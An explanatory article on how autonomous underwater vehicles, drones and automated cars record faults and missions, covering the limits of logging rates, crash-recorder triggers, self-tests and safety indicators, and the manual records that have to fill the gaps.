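# Fault and mission logs of autonomous systems as safety evidence, and their limits

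## Mission logs, fault logs and what they are used to prove

Autonomous vehicles, vessels, aircraft and software agents keep electronic records of their own operation. A mission log records a system's position, speed, commands, system states and messages over the course of one run. A fault log records the warnings, errors and failed self-tests that the system itself detected. Operators, investigators and regulators rely heavily on both kinds of log as evidence about safety, because often nobody was close enough to see what happened.

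The best-documented case is the autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), an uncrewed submersible that follows a planned mission without continuous human control. Seawater absorbs radio signals, including GPS, within metres, so for most of a dive the crew on the ship receives only short acoustic messages. The detailed record stays on the vehicle until it returns.

### The records of one dive

Sentry is a deep-diving AUV that the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution operates for American ocean scientists, mostly to map and photograph the seabed. Lindzey (2020), one of the software engineers on the ship, described a typical dive in *At Sea With Sentry*. The crew first works through a launch checklist, "built up out of years of mistakes". Weights then pull the vehicle down at about 0.6 metres per second, and it drops them when one of its sonars detects the bottom. It swims pre-programmed survey lines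 for 8 to more than 20 hours and then circles in a holding pattern. When the ship is in position, an operator commands the vehicle to release a second set of weights, and it floats up, which can take well over an hour in deep water.

Sentry logs data throughout a dive. The National Deep Submergence Facility's *Data Deliverables Summary for AUV Sentry* lists records of the vehicle's navigation, thruster and fin motor behaviour, batteries, housing temperatures, mission controller goals, every acoustic message sent or received, and software status. Very little of this reaches the ship during the dive. Once a minute the vehicle transmits its depth, altitude above the bottom, heading, speed and estimated position. The operator on watch can request more, such as the state of the fin motors, in 64-byte messages.

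The crew also keeps manual records, which cover anything a person has to write down or enter: maintenance, inspections, repairs, decisions, observations and causes. Australian crews who follow the AUV Field Manual's *Onboard sample acquisition* chapter enter the pre-start checks in a trip log, note any test failure specifically, and record when each survey line starts. If the vehicle snags or stops communicating, they log its last known position. The Sentry team also writes a report after a cruise. NOAA's *Operations Report* (2017), on an Atlantic cruise, gives the vehicle's configuration, the basic performance of the vehicle and its sensors, and statistics and a narrative for each dive.

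Different people use different parts of the data from a dive. Scientists take the maps, photographs and water measurements, and seldom open the raw vehicle data. The vehicle team looks at engineering plots, such as thruster current against time, to find the parts of a dive that need closer study. The committees that oversee the research fleet see a summary. The 2025 season review by UNOLS, the consortium of American institutions that coordinates academic research ships, listed four drop-weight failures on one Sentry cruise and three fin-motor failures on another (UNOLS, 2026).

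Lindzey recounts a dive for which the automatic and manual records each contained information missing from the other. The person on watch saw that Sentry was struggling to hold its altitude at one metre per second and ordered it to slow down. Sentry then followed its survey lines and finished part of the survey. The crew discovered only after recovery that a fin motor had failed. The vehicle's logs would contain the uneven altitude and the new speed setting, but the reason for the order and what the crew found on deck would be lost unless somebody wrote them down.

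### Faults, losses and exposure

A fault is a logged or observed departure from intended operation, which may or may not affect the mission. A loss is a serious outcome, meaning a lost vehicle, an injury or death, or major damage, and it is what safety assessment is about. Operators of uncrewed aircraft call a loss a mishap, which military users define as a lost aircraft, a lost life or damage above $1 million (Griffiths, Brito and colleagues, *Reliability of Two REMUS-100 AUVs Based on Fault Log Analysis and*).

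Most faults fall far short of that line. The Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute in California puts raw vehicle logs online, and its file for 18 June 2025 records an everyday fault (MBARI, 2025). At 14:00:36 the connection to the Doppler velocity log, a sonar that measures the vehicle's speed over the bottom, timed out. The software registered a "Communications Fault", switched the instrument off, and cleared the fault 1.2 seconds after it began. The instrument returned a few incomplete readings over the next few minutes, but the mission continued. The vehicle surfaced to report, got a GPS fix, sent some compressed log files by satellite, and started its next dive at 14:12.

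The entry still records a real departure from intended operation. An AUV without velocity readings has to estimate how far it has drifted, and an hour-long outage under ice could lead to the loss of the vehicle. A fault's consequences also depend on when it occurs. On the REMUS 100, a small AUV that two people can handle from a boat, a ground fault means that seawater has reached an electrical circuit. An engineer from the manufacturer, quoted by Griffiths and colleagues, said that such a fault stops a mission from starting but does not abort one already under way. Another REMUS message, "Vehicle stuck on surface; attempting to drive it down", usually means only that waves or buoyancy delayed the dive by 10 to 20 seconds.

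Counts of faults or losses don't mean much without exposure, which is the amount of operation, in missions, hours or distance, during which an event could have happened. Ten faults in ten hours is a hundred times the rate of ten faults in a thousand hours. The right unit depends on the hazard. A crew can lose or damage an AUV while launching or recovering it, and that risk grows with the number of missions, regardless of their length. For a seal that slowly lets in water, hours at depth are the better measure.

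### Four questions

People put four questions to these records, and a log that answers one of them well can be nearly useless for another.

To estimate how often faults occur, an analyst needs a count of faults, the matching exposure (including missions without faults), and a rule for what counts as one fault. The single timeout in the MBARI log produced four error or fault lines in under a tenth of a second, so counting lines would count that event four times.

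The direct way to estimate the likelihood of a serious loss is to count missions and losses for one type of vehicle in each kind of environment. Griffiths and colleagues consider this impractical for AUVs at present because a single operator has too few missions and losses, though operators could pool their data as the uncrewed-aircraft community has done. The alternative is to start from faults and judge how likely each one is to end in a loss. Griffiths and Trembanis argue that the likelihood of loss depends on the vehicle's fault history, the environment, and how the consequences of a fault change with the environment. For example, a flat battery delays the crew by an afternoon in a sheltered bay but probably leads to the loss of the vehicle under an ice shelf. Logs don't record this difference, so estimates of this kind rely on expert judgement as well as records.

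To tell whether safety is getting worse, an operator needs to measure the same safety indicators repeatedly, on comparable operations and under unchanged definitions. A safety indicator is a measurable quantity used to judge how safe an operation is. *Safety performance monitoring of autonomous marine systems* (Thieme and Utne) develops a set of them for a REMUS 100 and separates two types. Outcome indicators count unwanted events that have happened, such as water getting into the hull without the leak sensors detecting it. Early warning indicators measure the condition of the safeguards meant to prevent such events, for instance the percentage of time that critical sensors work without fault. Trends are easy to misread. For example, a software update that adds a new warning message will raise the number of logged faults even if the vehicle is as safe as before.

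To explain why an event happened, a detailed account of one mission is more useful than a long series of missions. The account should cover the order of events, the state of the vehicle beforehand, what people did, and what they found when they opened the vehicle up. Causal analysis identifies the conditions that produced an event, meaning those that would have prevented it if changed. The Sentry team had to do this after failing to complete three of four deep dives on an expedition in 2024. UNOLS (2025) lists problems from that analysis, including water in a thruster and a descent weight that did not release.

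*Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) uses a household example to show how much detail can be needed to answer a causal question. Someone leaves a cleaning robot in a room with a vase and returns to find the vase in pieces. The robot's log contains a series of bumper contacts, but hitting a wall looks the same in the log as hitting a vase. An expert might notice that wall contacts come about 30 seconds apart when the robot crosses the room and 5 seconds apart when it turns in a corner, so a contact after 15 seconds suggests an unexpected obstacle. Even then, the robot may have bumped into a cat, and the startled cat may have knocked over the vase. Nobody had thought to log the robot's position, though a reading every five seconds might have shown what happened.

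### From event to evidence

Before anyone can use an event as evidence, it has to pass along a chain of seven links, and the chain can break at each of them:

1. The event happens, but a rare one may not occur at all in the period on record, although the danger is there.
2. The system or a person detects it, unless the sensor fails or no sensor covers that part of the machine.
3. The system or a person writes it down, unless the designers provided no entry for it or the crew was too busy.
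4. The record survives, unless newer data overwrites it or the vehicle sinks with it.
5. Somebody reads it, which may never happen if the mission looked successful.
6. Somebody classifies it, and may take a harmless warning for a failure or a failure for a harmless warning.
7. It supports an inference, unless the analyst draws a conclusion that the entry, though correct, does not bear out.

Kacianka and colleagues require that the events in a record really happened, that the record contains everything it should, and that nobody and nothing can alter it afterwards. These requirements cover the steps from detecting an event to preserving its record. Engineers can do much to meet them through design, but a logging system captures only events that its designers expected and its sensors can detect.

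A second source often makes up for a missing or false record. Leak sensors in the lower half of a REMUS 100 should detect water and abort the mission. If they fail, Thieme and Utne point out, the crew will still find the water when they clean and inspect the vehicle, and a maintenance entry can then fill the gap in the fault log. On one Sentry dive, a corrupted bit in a sensor reading caused an error in the vehicle's position estimate, and the vehicle began to run away. The person on watch recognised the problem and intervened. An investigator with only that estimate would have had a false track for that part of the dive, but the ship's acoustic tracking provides an independent position.

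Reading and classifying log entries depends on people who know the machine. Sentry engineer Allisa Dalpe told Nautilus Live (2024) that troubleshooting is "not something you can get from a book." A log that MBARI (2018) published contains the entry "DROP WEIGHT MISSING" three times within about an hour, at the highest level of severity. At sea this would be a serious fault, because the drop weight brings an AUV back to the surface in an emergency. But the vehicle was very probably on a bench or on deck with its housing open. A setting called "vehicleOpen" was switched on, an operator was typing commands, the satellite receiver never got a position, and the velocity sonar never got a valid reading. A program that counted critical faults would have added all three entries to the vehicle's record.

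### Where the records enter a safety case

The most formal use of operating records is in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems for the British defence laboratory Dstl. They build each case from claims about the system, factual evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test directly, so the writers of the case divide it into narrower claims until evidence can support or refute each one.

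Suppose one of the narrower claims is that an AUV will abort its mission if water enters the hull. The evidence might be bench tests of the leak sensors and the logs of two hundred missions. The argument would have to be that those missions resemble the planned ones, and that the crew inspected the hull after every mission and so would have found any leak the sensors missed.

Bloomfield and colleagues call a reason for doubt a defeater and distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater gives reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a maintenance entry about water in the hull after a mission that the vehicle did not abort. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim. If the crew skipped the inspection after half of the missions, the claim may still be true, but logs from those missions that record no fault are weak evidence for it. Logs and manual records can therefore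 provide reasons to doubt a claim as well as evidence for it.

Records still matter after the system enters service. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, treats every safety claim as limited to one configuration, one range of tasks and one environment. A change of hardware, software, calibration or task can invalidate even a well-supported claim, and operators need monitoring, incident response and controlled updates to keep it valid. If the leak sensors have changed since last year, two hundred uneventful missions with the old ones are weak evidence about the new ones. An analyst has to know what was on board for each mission to tell which missions still count as evidence. For many of Sentry's instruments, the crew's pre-dive routine records this information in a file of serial numbers and settings for every dive.

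## What autonomous vehicles record automatically

An autonomous vehicle produces more data than it can keep, so its designers have to decide before the first trip which signals to record, how often and for how long. An investigator can later work only with what they chose. In most on-board recorders, a logger selects some of the messages that sensors and software publish, timestamps them and places them in a buffer in fast memory. A trigger or a schedule then moves them to long-term storage, where newer data eventually overwrite them.

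### How a drone writes its flight log

PX4 is open-source autopilot software for drones, and its public documentation covers most of these steps. Programs on the drone exchange data through named channels called topics. For example, the gyroscope's driver publishes rotation rates on one topic, and another program publishes the drone's estimated position on another. The logger subscribes to a list of topics and copies their messages into a file. According to PX4's *ULog File Format*, the messages cover device inputs such as sensors and the pilot's remote control, internal states such as processor load and attitude, and lines of text, including errors. One file serves as both mission log and fault log. It also contains the software version and parameter settings, so an analyst can check which configuration the drone flew with.

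Logging takes processor time and writing capacity, and both are scarce on a small flight computer. A PX4 tutorial gives the example of a topic that carries 1,000 messages a second. Logging all of them would take so much capacity that the logger would drop messages from other topics. The engineer therefore sets a minimum interval for each topic. With an interval of 100 milliseconds, the logger keeps only ten of the 1,000 messages each second.

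A low logging rate can hide a fault or make it look like a different one. Suppose a chipped propeller makes the frame vibrate 81 times a second. To capture the vibration, the logger must take more than 162 readings a second. At ten readings a second, each reading falls slightly later in the vibration's cycle than the one before, so the plotted readings form a smooth wave that repeats once a second. An analyst would see a slow wobble that never happened and might look for a fault in the flight controller.

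The list of topics matters as much as the rates. Users can put their own list on the memory card, but *Advanced Logging*, a PX4 guide, warns that it replaces the default list. Someone who lists only the vibration topics will get a log with no battery data. Engineers can also mark a topic as optional, so that PX4 logs it only if some program publishes it. The tutorial's example is the status of a combustion engine, which an electric drone doesn't have. If a drone has a combustion engine but the program that monitors it never starts, the engine status will be missing from the log, just as it would be for an electric drone.

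Log messages wait in a buffer before they reach the memory card, because the card can't always accept them. Most of the cards that PX4's developers tested paused several times a minute, for several hundred milliseconds at a time. If the logger produces 50 kilobytes a second and has an empty 12-kilobyte buffer when a pause begins, the buffer fills after 240 milliseconds. If the pause lasts 400 milliseconds, the drone loses the last 160 milliseconds of data. A larger buffer would prevent this, but it would leave less memory for other programs.

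PX4 marks gaps in its logs where data were lost. *ulog_messages.h*, a Robot Operating System (ROS) source file for software that reads these logs, lists "dropout" as a separate message type, which gives the length of the gap in milliseconds. The message doesn't recover the lost data, but it lets an analyst tell a logging gap from a sensor that stopped working. Without it, both would appear as a stretch of time with no readings.

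By default, PX4 starts a log when the pilot arms the motors and closes it when the pilot disarms them, so it records a safe flight as fully as a crash. When the memory card runs short of space, the logger deletes the oldest files. A sudden loss of power erases any data still in the buffer, which would cover the last moments before a crash.

### Crash recorders and their triggers

Cars have for decades carried a much more selective device, the event data recorder (EDR). It holds the last few seconds of data in a circular buffer, where each new reading overwrites the oldest, and copies the buffer's contents to permanent memory only when a recording trigger occurs.

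In the United States, Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets minimum requirements for event data recorders in most light vehicles that have them, but it doesn't require carmakers to install them. The recorder must save data when the vehicle's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. During the impact, it stores the change in velocity 100 times a second for up to a quarter of a second. The rule long required two readings a second for the five seconds before the crash, covering the vehicle's speed, the throttle or accelerator position, and whether the brake was on.

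In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) extended this pre-crash recording to 20 seconds and raised the rate from two readings a second to ten. The rule as published gave most carmakers until September 2027 to comply. A car at 100 km/h travels about 14 metres between readings at the old rate and just under 3 metres at the new one. A 0.3-second touch of the brake may be missing from the older record but will appear in about three readings of the newer one.

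The change raises the number of values recorded per crash for the three required signals from 30 to about 600. That is still very little data compared with a drone log, but carmakers have to redesign and retest a control unit that also fires the airbags. The same dispute arose over the next version of the UN's rules for crash recorders. Regulators wanted ten readings a second to help reconstruct accidents, and industry objected to the burden. In March 2026 the working group chose ten readings a second over two, according to meeting notes summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

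Recording for longer doesn't help if a crash is too mild to trigger the recorder to save the data. If a car weighing 1,800 kilograms hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h and the two then move at the same speed, conservation of momentum means that the car slows by only about 2 km/h. Hard braking would slow the car by another 4 or 5 km/h in 150 milliseconds. The total is still below the American threshold, so unless a restraint deploys, the rule doesn't require the recorder to save anything. Rule-makers can close this gap with a separate trigger, and the UN working group's planned revision includes conditions for saving and locking data after a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

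Lowering the threshold for every kind of event would create a different problem, because the recorder's permanent memory is small. Part 563 requires the recorder to lock the data from a crash in which an airbag deploys, so that they can't be overwritten. The recorder needs room for only two events without an airbag deployment. Once the memory is full, the carmaker may program it either to overwrite an earlier event of this kind or to ignore the new one. If potholes could trigger a recording, they could displace the record of a collision or prevent the recorder from saving it.

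A 40-tonne lorry may hit a cyclist with no measurable jolt, but the driver will usually stop afterwards, so heavy-vehicle recorders also treat the vehicle's last stop as a trigger. Lorries stop many times a day, however, and saving every stop would fill the permanent memory with data from traffic lights and loading bays. To avoid this, a July 2026 proposal, *UN R169* (2026), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the negotiations on vehicle rules, would let the recorder keep certain last-stop data in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. The recorder would copy the data to permanent memory when another trigger occurred or somebody turned off the vehicle's master switch. If damage cut the recorder's power before either happened, the data would be lost.

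### A fault that begins before the saved window

The length of the recording before the trigger determines which causes an investigator can see. For example, the cooling for an automated car's electric steering motor might fail 90 seconds before a collision. The motor's temperature then rises from 70 °C by half a degree a second. Ten seconds before the collision, it reaches 110 °C, and the motor's controller reduces the steering force to prevent damage. The car comes to a bend, can't turn sharply enough and hits a barrier.

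In one example, the recorder saves the motor's temperature and steering force. With a five-second window, both signals look steady, with the motor hot and the steering weak, so the investigator can't tell whether the force dropped ten seconds or ten minutes before the crash. A 20-second window shows the temperature climbing from 105 °C to 110 °C and the force dropping when it reaches 110 °C. This is strong evidence that overheating weakened the steering, but it doesn't show why the motor overheated. In this example, the cooling failed 70 seconds before the window opened, but a motor that had been working hard on a winding road could produce the same 20 seconds of data.

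A recorder can cover a longer period with the same memory by taking readings less often. Twenty seconds at ten readings a second makes 200 readings for each signal. At one reading every ten seconds, 200 readings would cover 33 minutes and show the temperature leaving its normal level. They would be useless for studying the impact, so a designer who wants to capture both sudden and gradual faults needs a fast record of the last seconds and a slow record of the whole trip. A single entry with the time and the words "steering force reduced" would also help and would take only a few bytes.

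Real crash recorders may record less useful data in this case than the example assumes. Part 563 doesn't list the steering motor's temperature, and it covers steering wheel position only if the carmaker chooses to record it. Investigators would learn the car's speed and whether it braked.

A list this short made more sense when every car had a driver to question. *J3197_202107 Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from the engineering society SAE, points out that an automated driving system could be the only witness of a collision, and defines a minimum set of data for it to record. SAE's *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles (ADS-DVs)* recommends 39 data elements, chosen to show what the system "saw" and "did". Speed and brake readings alone would be the same whether the car never detected a pedestrian or detected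 the pedestrian and kept going. The cause lies in the sensors or perception software in the first case, and in the planning or brakes in the second.

### Clocks and the last entry

Modern vehicles contain many computers, each with its own clock. Suppose the camera's computer logs a pedestrian at 0.30 seconds past noon, and the brake controller logs a braking request at 0.20 seconds past. Either the car started to brake for some other reason, or the brake controller's clock is more than a tenth of a second behind the camera computer's. These explanations lead to very different conclusions about the software, and the two entries alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

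An ordinary quartz clock can gain or lose about 20 seconds in every million. Over a 20-hour dive that comes to 1.4 seconds, and an AUV can't correct it by GPS until it surfaces. A car can correct its clocks continuously, from satellites or over its internal network. *AV Data Recorder and DSSAD Hardware*, a set of engineering notes, recommends that the recorder also log the measured difference between clocks, so that an analyst can correct the times afterwards. The notes also recommend giving the recorder enough reserve power to finish writing the last event in a crash, and keeping it separate from the system that stores bulk sensor data, so that an overload in that system doesn't stop the recorder.

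UN Regulation 160, the international rule for crash recorders in cars and vans, leaves out the date and time of the event and the vehicle's location and identification number (text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database). The recorder measures time only from the trigger. Leaving out these details protects the driver's privacy, but an investigator who finds two events in the memory needs other evidence, such as a repair bill or a phone video, to work out which one belongs to the crash.

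### The UN data storage requirement

Regulators of automated cars also need to know who was driving, the person or the system. A crash recorder doesn't answer this directly, so the UN rules add a second device, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The requirement first appeared in UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Under that regulation, the device must record an entry each time one of these things happens:

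- The driver or the system activates or deactivates automated driving.
- The system asks the driver to take over.
- The system reduces or suppresses the driver's input.
- An emergency manoeuvre starts or ends.
- The system begins a manoeuvre to bring the car to a safe stop.
- The car detects a collision, or the crash recorder's trigger fires.
- The system or the vehicle suffers a severe failure.

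Each entry includes the date, the time to within a second and, where relevant, the reason, such as the driver taking hold of the steering wheel. When several entries have the same time, the record must also show their order. For example, if the system handed over control and the car hit something within the same second, their order could determine who was responsible.

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted global rules for vehicles that perform the entire driving task (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to two different treaties. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country must bring into its own law. The other is UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and light four-wheelers.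 According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. But the notice for Regulation 185, which the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

Both versions require a DSSAD that does more than the lane-keeping one. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* separates two kinds of record. The first is a series of time-stamped events, recorded when somebody activates or deactivates the automated feature, when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for (its operational design domain), or when the system responds to a problem by falling back to a safer state. The second is a time series, meaning repeated readings of the vehicle's motion and sensor information, saved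 around a triggering event such as a collision. An April 2026 correction to the draft, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), required the time series to include images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

If the perception software misses a cyclist, the cyclist will not appear in its log of detected objects, and only an image can show that the cyclist was there. The seven seconds after the trigger also matter, because an automated vehicle can cause further harm after the first impact, for example by driving on with someone trapped underneath. The cameras and the recorder need power throughout this period to capture it.

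The industry objects to the triggers chosen for lorries and buses. The new rules partly rely on the triggers of existing crash recorders, which for heavy vehicles include the last stop, the activation of certain safety systems, and sudden deceleration. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) argues that these are unreliable signs of a crash. The two associations, which represent carmakers and parts suppliers, consider sudden deceleration too sensitive for a device that has to keep time series for several months. They prefer a trigger based on a detected collision, together with either a restraint system's signal or a new independent trigger. The objection has merit, because a bus brakes sharply every day in city traffic and each 14-second set of images takes up far more space than a crash recorder's few hundred numbers. The associations' members would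 also save money by storing less.

The device may also miss informative events in which nobody gets hurt. If an automated car swerves at the last moment and avoids a child, a device triggered by collisions won't save the time series. The working group has left near misses for a second phase. According to its March 2026 notes, members still had to clarify the concept of a near miss and what such data would contribute to safety. Until the second phase, information about near misses will depend on what manufacturers choose to keep and on their separate duty to monitor and report on vehicles in service.

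Manufacturers may store the data on the vehicle or elsewhere, as long as the data are easy to retrieve through an electronic interface that follows a public standard, according to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. If the vehicle has controls for a human driver, its own display must show when the automated feature was on or off, although data-protection rules limit who can see the times. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary of the draft Global Technical Regulation, adds that the device must protect data against unauthorised access and manipulation. The manufacturer must also supply the information needed to interpret the output, because an investigator might otherwise have an intact file of fault codes and no way of knowing what they mean.

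Storing data away from the vehicle protects it from fire and water, but only if the vehicle managed to send it. Meeting summaries on GlobalAutoRegs show that in February 2026 the working group agreed on wording for power and communication failures but left the question of fire-resistant storage open. Fire resistance matters most for battery-electric vehicles, whose fires can burn for hours.

Applied to the car with the overheated steering motor, the three recorders would leave very different evidence:

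| Recorder | Period covered | Evidence of the steering failure |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous log of the PX4 type | The whole trip | The temperature rise from its start, if the motor's temperature is on the list of topics |
| US crash recorder, after the 2024 change | 20 seconds before the crash | Speed, throttle and brake readings, with nothing about the motor |
| UN data storage system | Events throughout the trip, and images from 7 seconds before the crash to 7 seconds after | The time of a fallback response, if the system noticed the weak steering, and images of the car missing the bend |

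A continuous log gives the best account of a slow fault, but only if an engineer thought to record the right signal. The UN device instead depends on the automated system recognising the failure when it happens.

### What a self-test can detect

Software recognises a fault only if an engineer has written a test for it. Most self-tests are simple. A timeout test checks whether a sensor has replied within a set time, a range test checks whether its reading is physically plausible, and a comparison test checks whether two sensors agree.

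The communications fault in MBARI's AUV log was a timeout. If the velocity sonar had instead kept responding but reported speeds 10 percent too low, it would have passed the timeout test. It would also have passed a range test, because 0.9 metres per second is as plausible a speed for an AUV as 1.0. After an hour at a true speed of 1 metre per second, the vehicle would have underestimated the distance it had travelled by 360 metres, and the fault log would have been empty. A GPS fix at the surface would have revealed the error but not when it began.

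Comparing two sensors catches many faults of this kind, but not those that affect both sensors in the same way. Two pressure sensors behind the same blocked inlet will agree and both be wrong. Crash recorders can also miss sensor faults. UN Regulation 160 requires the recorder to register that a sensor has failed. Without that record, a reading of zero might pass for a real measurement. But a sensor that sticks at a believable value may not count as failed, and the recorder will then store that value.

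Self-tests also produce warnings when nothing is wrong. If a test runs ten times a second and electrical noise makes it fail once in a million runs, a single vehicle will log a false warning about every 28 hours of operation. A fleet of 100 vehicles, each working eight hours a day, will log about 29 a day. Engineers usually deal with this by having the software log a warning only after several failures in a row. Requiring ten failures in a row removes almost all the random warnings, but the software will then also miss a loose connector that cuts out for half a second on every rough stretch of road, which may be the first sign of a break.

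Other warnings are accurate but harmless, like the REMUS message about being stuck on the surface. A drone that loses one of its two compasses can fly home using the other. It is normal for a satellite receiver to report no position in the first minute after startup but serious in the middle of a flight, and the fault entry may be identical in both cases.

To tell them apart, an analyst needs the mission log for the same moments, which shows whether the vehicle was moving, which mode it was in, whether a backup took over, and what the vehicle did next. PX4 makes this fairly easy because it writes error messages and sensor readings to one file, using one clock. If a recorder stores only a fault code and a time, the analyst has to find the rest elsewhere, often in the notes of the person who was there.

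## What people have to record by hand

Some safety evidence exists only in manual records. Thieme and Utne's 2017 study gives a rough idea of how much. They developed 16 safety indicators for a REMUS 100, an AUV operated by the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), and listed where the data for each indicator would come from. Ten of the indicators require someone to record something by hand.

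### From safeguards to indicators

The main hazard in the study is losing the vehicle. Thieme and Utne group its causes into water in the hull, poor planning and internal faults. The five safeguards against them are inspection and maintenance, procedures, instruments and alarms, communication, and emergency arrangements.

For each safeguard, they look for at least one outcome indicator and one early warning indicator. This follows a method that Britain's Health and Safety Executive developed with the chemical industry, in which the two kinds of indicator check each other. For example, if a crew completes all its maintenance on time but faults due to poor maintenance keep occurring, the early warning indicator looks good while the outcome indicator looks bad. The crew is probably measuring the wrong thing, since maintenance can be done on time but carelessly.

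Safeguards protect only against dangers that somebody foresaw. Thieme and Utne therefore add a third group of indicators to measure resilience, meaning an organisation's ability to notice and handle the unexpected. They take these from a second method, which divides resilience into eight factors, such as anticipation, attention and redundancy. The early warning indicators already cover three factors, and six resilience indicators cover the other five.

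Every candidate has to meet five criteria:

1. Its relationship to safety is evident, and people understand it.
2. People or instruments can observe it and measure it well enough.
3. The data already exist, or somebody could collect them.
4. Other people can repeat and verify the measurement.
5. It is hard to manipulate.

Thieme and Utne illustrate this with instruments and alarms, where two of four candidate measures failed. One was the number of safety-critical faults that did not make the vehicle abort its mission. Analysts would first have to agree on which faults are critical, and two analysts could get different numbers from the same log. The other was the percentage of faults in critical subsystems that the self-tests detect. To calculate it, the crew would also have to count the faults that the self-tests missed, which they may have no other way of finding.

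The full set has five outcome indicators (O), five early warning indicators (EW) and six resilience indicators (R). The last column below follows Thieme and Utne's table of data sources.

| | What it measures | Safeguard or factor | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | Faults due to wrong or missing maintenance | Inspection and maintenance | Manual record, partly the fault log |
| O2 | Incidents where a necessary procedure was unavailable during a mission | Procedures | Manual record |
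| O3 | Times the leak sensors missed water in the hull | Instruments and alarms | Manual record, partly the fault log |
| O4 | Percentage of missions with an unplanned loss of contact for over 30 minutes | Communication | Manual record, partly loggable |
| O5 | Losses of the vehicle, including temporary ones | Emergency arrangements | Manual record, partly the mission log |
| EW1 | Percentage of maintenance and inspections completed on time | Inspection and maintenance | Manual record |
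| EW2 | Percentage of procedures revised on time | Procedures | Manual record |
| EW3 | Percentage of time that critical sensors work without fault | Instruments and alarms | Fault log |
| EW4 | Percentage of expected status messages received | Communication | Loggable with extra effort |
| EW5 | Percentage of recoveries within 15 minutes of the mission's end | Emergency arrangements | Loggable with extra effort |
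| R1 | Percentage of missions whose hazards the team discussed beforehand | Anticipation | Manual record |
| R2 | Contacts with the seabed per hour | Anticipation | Fault log |
| R3 | Percentage of missions in which sea or weather exceeded the limits | Attention | Manual record |
| R4 | Average time between status messages | Resourcefulness and rapidity | Loggable with extra effort |
| R5 | Percentage of missions in which the monitoring laptop was unavailable for some of the time | Decision support | Manual record |
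| R6 | Number of alternative communication channels | Redundancy | Loggable with extra effort |

An indicator also needs thresholds, so that the team knows when to act. Thieme and Utne use four classes, from "critical" to "high", where "high" means good safety, and they work out two indicators in detail. The crew checks O3, the number of missed leaks, once a month. It is high with no missed leaks, low with one, and critical with two or more. EW3, the sensor indicator, is high at 99.5 percent or more, medium above 99, low above 97.5, and critical at 97.5 or below. On a five-hour mission, EW3 stays high if the critical sensors are faulty for no more than 90 seconds in total, and it becomes critical at seven and a half minutes.

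After a low or critical result, the team must find the cause and prevent a recurrence. After a missed leak, the vehicle also goes back to the supplier for repair. The thresholds for these results are judgements. Thieme and Utne acknowledge that they infer the link between their indicators and safety from other industries and do not demonstrate it, so there is no evidence that an AUV at 99.4 percent is in more danger than one at 99.6 percent.

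### What the vehicle can't log

According to the table of data sources, the fault log already contains the data for two indicators, EW3 and R2. Engineers could add the data for another four (EW4, EW5, R4 and R6) to the vehicle's logs with some extra effort. People have to record the other ten by hand, including all five outcome indicators. A crew relying on the logs alone therefore could not fully count any of the unwanted events the system is supposed to track.

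Most of the ten concern things that happen away from the vehicle or while it is switched off. A REMUS cannot detect a skipped inspection or an out-of-date procedure. When a vehicle is temporarily lost, the mission log may record its exact position, but only the crew knows that they spent three hours looking for it.

Thieme and Utne's table lists EW1, R3 and R5 as manual, but elsewhere in the paper they include all three among the indicators that software could capture automatically from the mission and fault logs. They then say that EW1 needs a journal or a computerised maintenance system. They also list O3 as automatic, although by their own description somebody has to find the water.

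The table is more plausible. An AUV can't measure the wind above the surface, and its log doesn't record a flat battery in a laptop on the boat. Thieme and Utne's conclusion that most of the 16 indicators could come from the fault logs, or from a little more automatic recording, is therefore too optimistic, since by the table's figures only six could.

### A trial on nine missions

Thieme and Utne tried the indicators on nine missions that NTNU's underwater robotics laboratory carried out between 6 August and 19 November 2015. They had only the electronic logs. Nobody had set up procedures for collecting the other data, so they could not assess all the indicators.

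Most of the logged faults were routine warnings, such as problems with the compass's correction table or messages about being stuck on the surface. The crew had to abort only one mission, after a thruster failure whose cause nobody recorded.

The most informative indicator was R2, contacts with the seabed. Thieme and Utne found relevant messages in three of the nine missions, with a particularly high rate in one, and suggest that the planners may have misjudged the terrain. However, their count combines two messages. "Vehicle stuck on bottom, attempting to float free" indicates contact, but "Vehicle at low altitude. Executing emergency climb" shows only that the vehicle came too close to the bottom, so some of the counted contacts may have been near misses. Fresh scratches on the hull would help distinguish the two if someone looked for them and recorded them.

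EW3, by contrast, stayed at 100 percent because no critical sensor failed in any of the nine missions. Thieme and Utne recommend checking at the next review whether the indicator is worth keeping. A constant 100 percent can't distinguish excellent sensors from mediocre ones. Even if a critical sensor failed in one mission out of 20 on average, there would be a 63 percent chance of nine missions without a failure.

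O3 has a more serious form of this weakness. It counts the leaks that the sensors missed, so in any month when no water enters the hull it is zero, which is in the best safety class, even if the leak sensors are unplugged. The relevant exposure is the number of leaks, and a well-kept vehicle may have none in a whole year. To find out whether the sensors work, the crew has to test them deliberately, for example by wetting a probe before launch, and record the result by hand.

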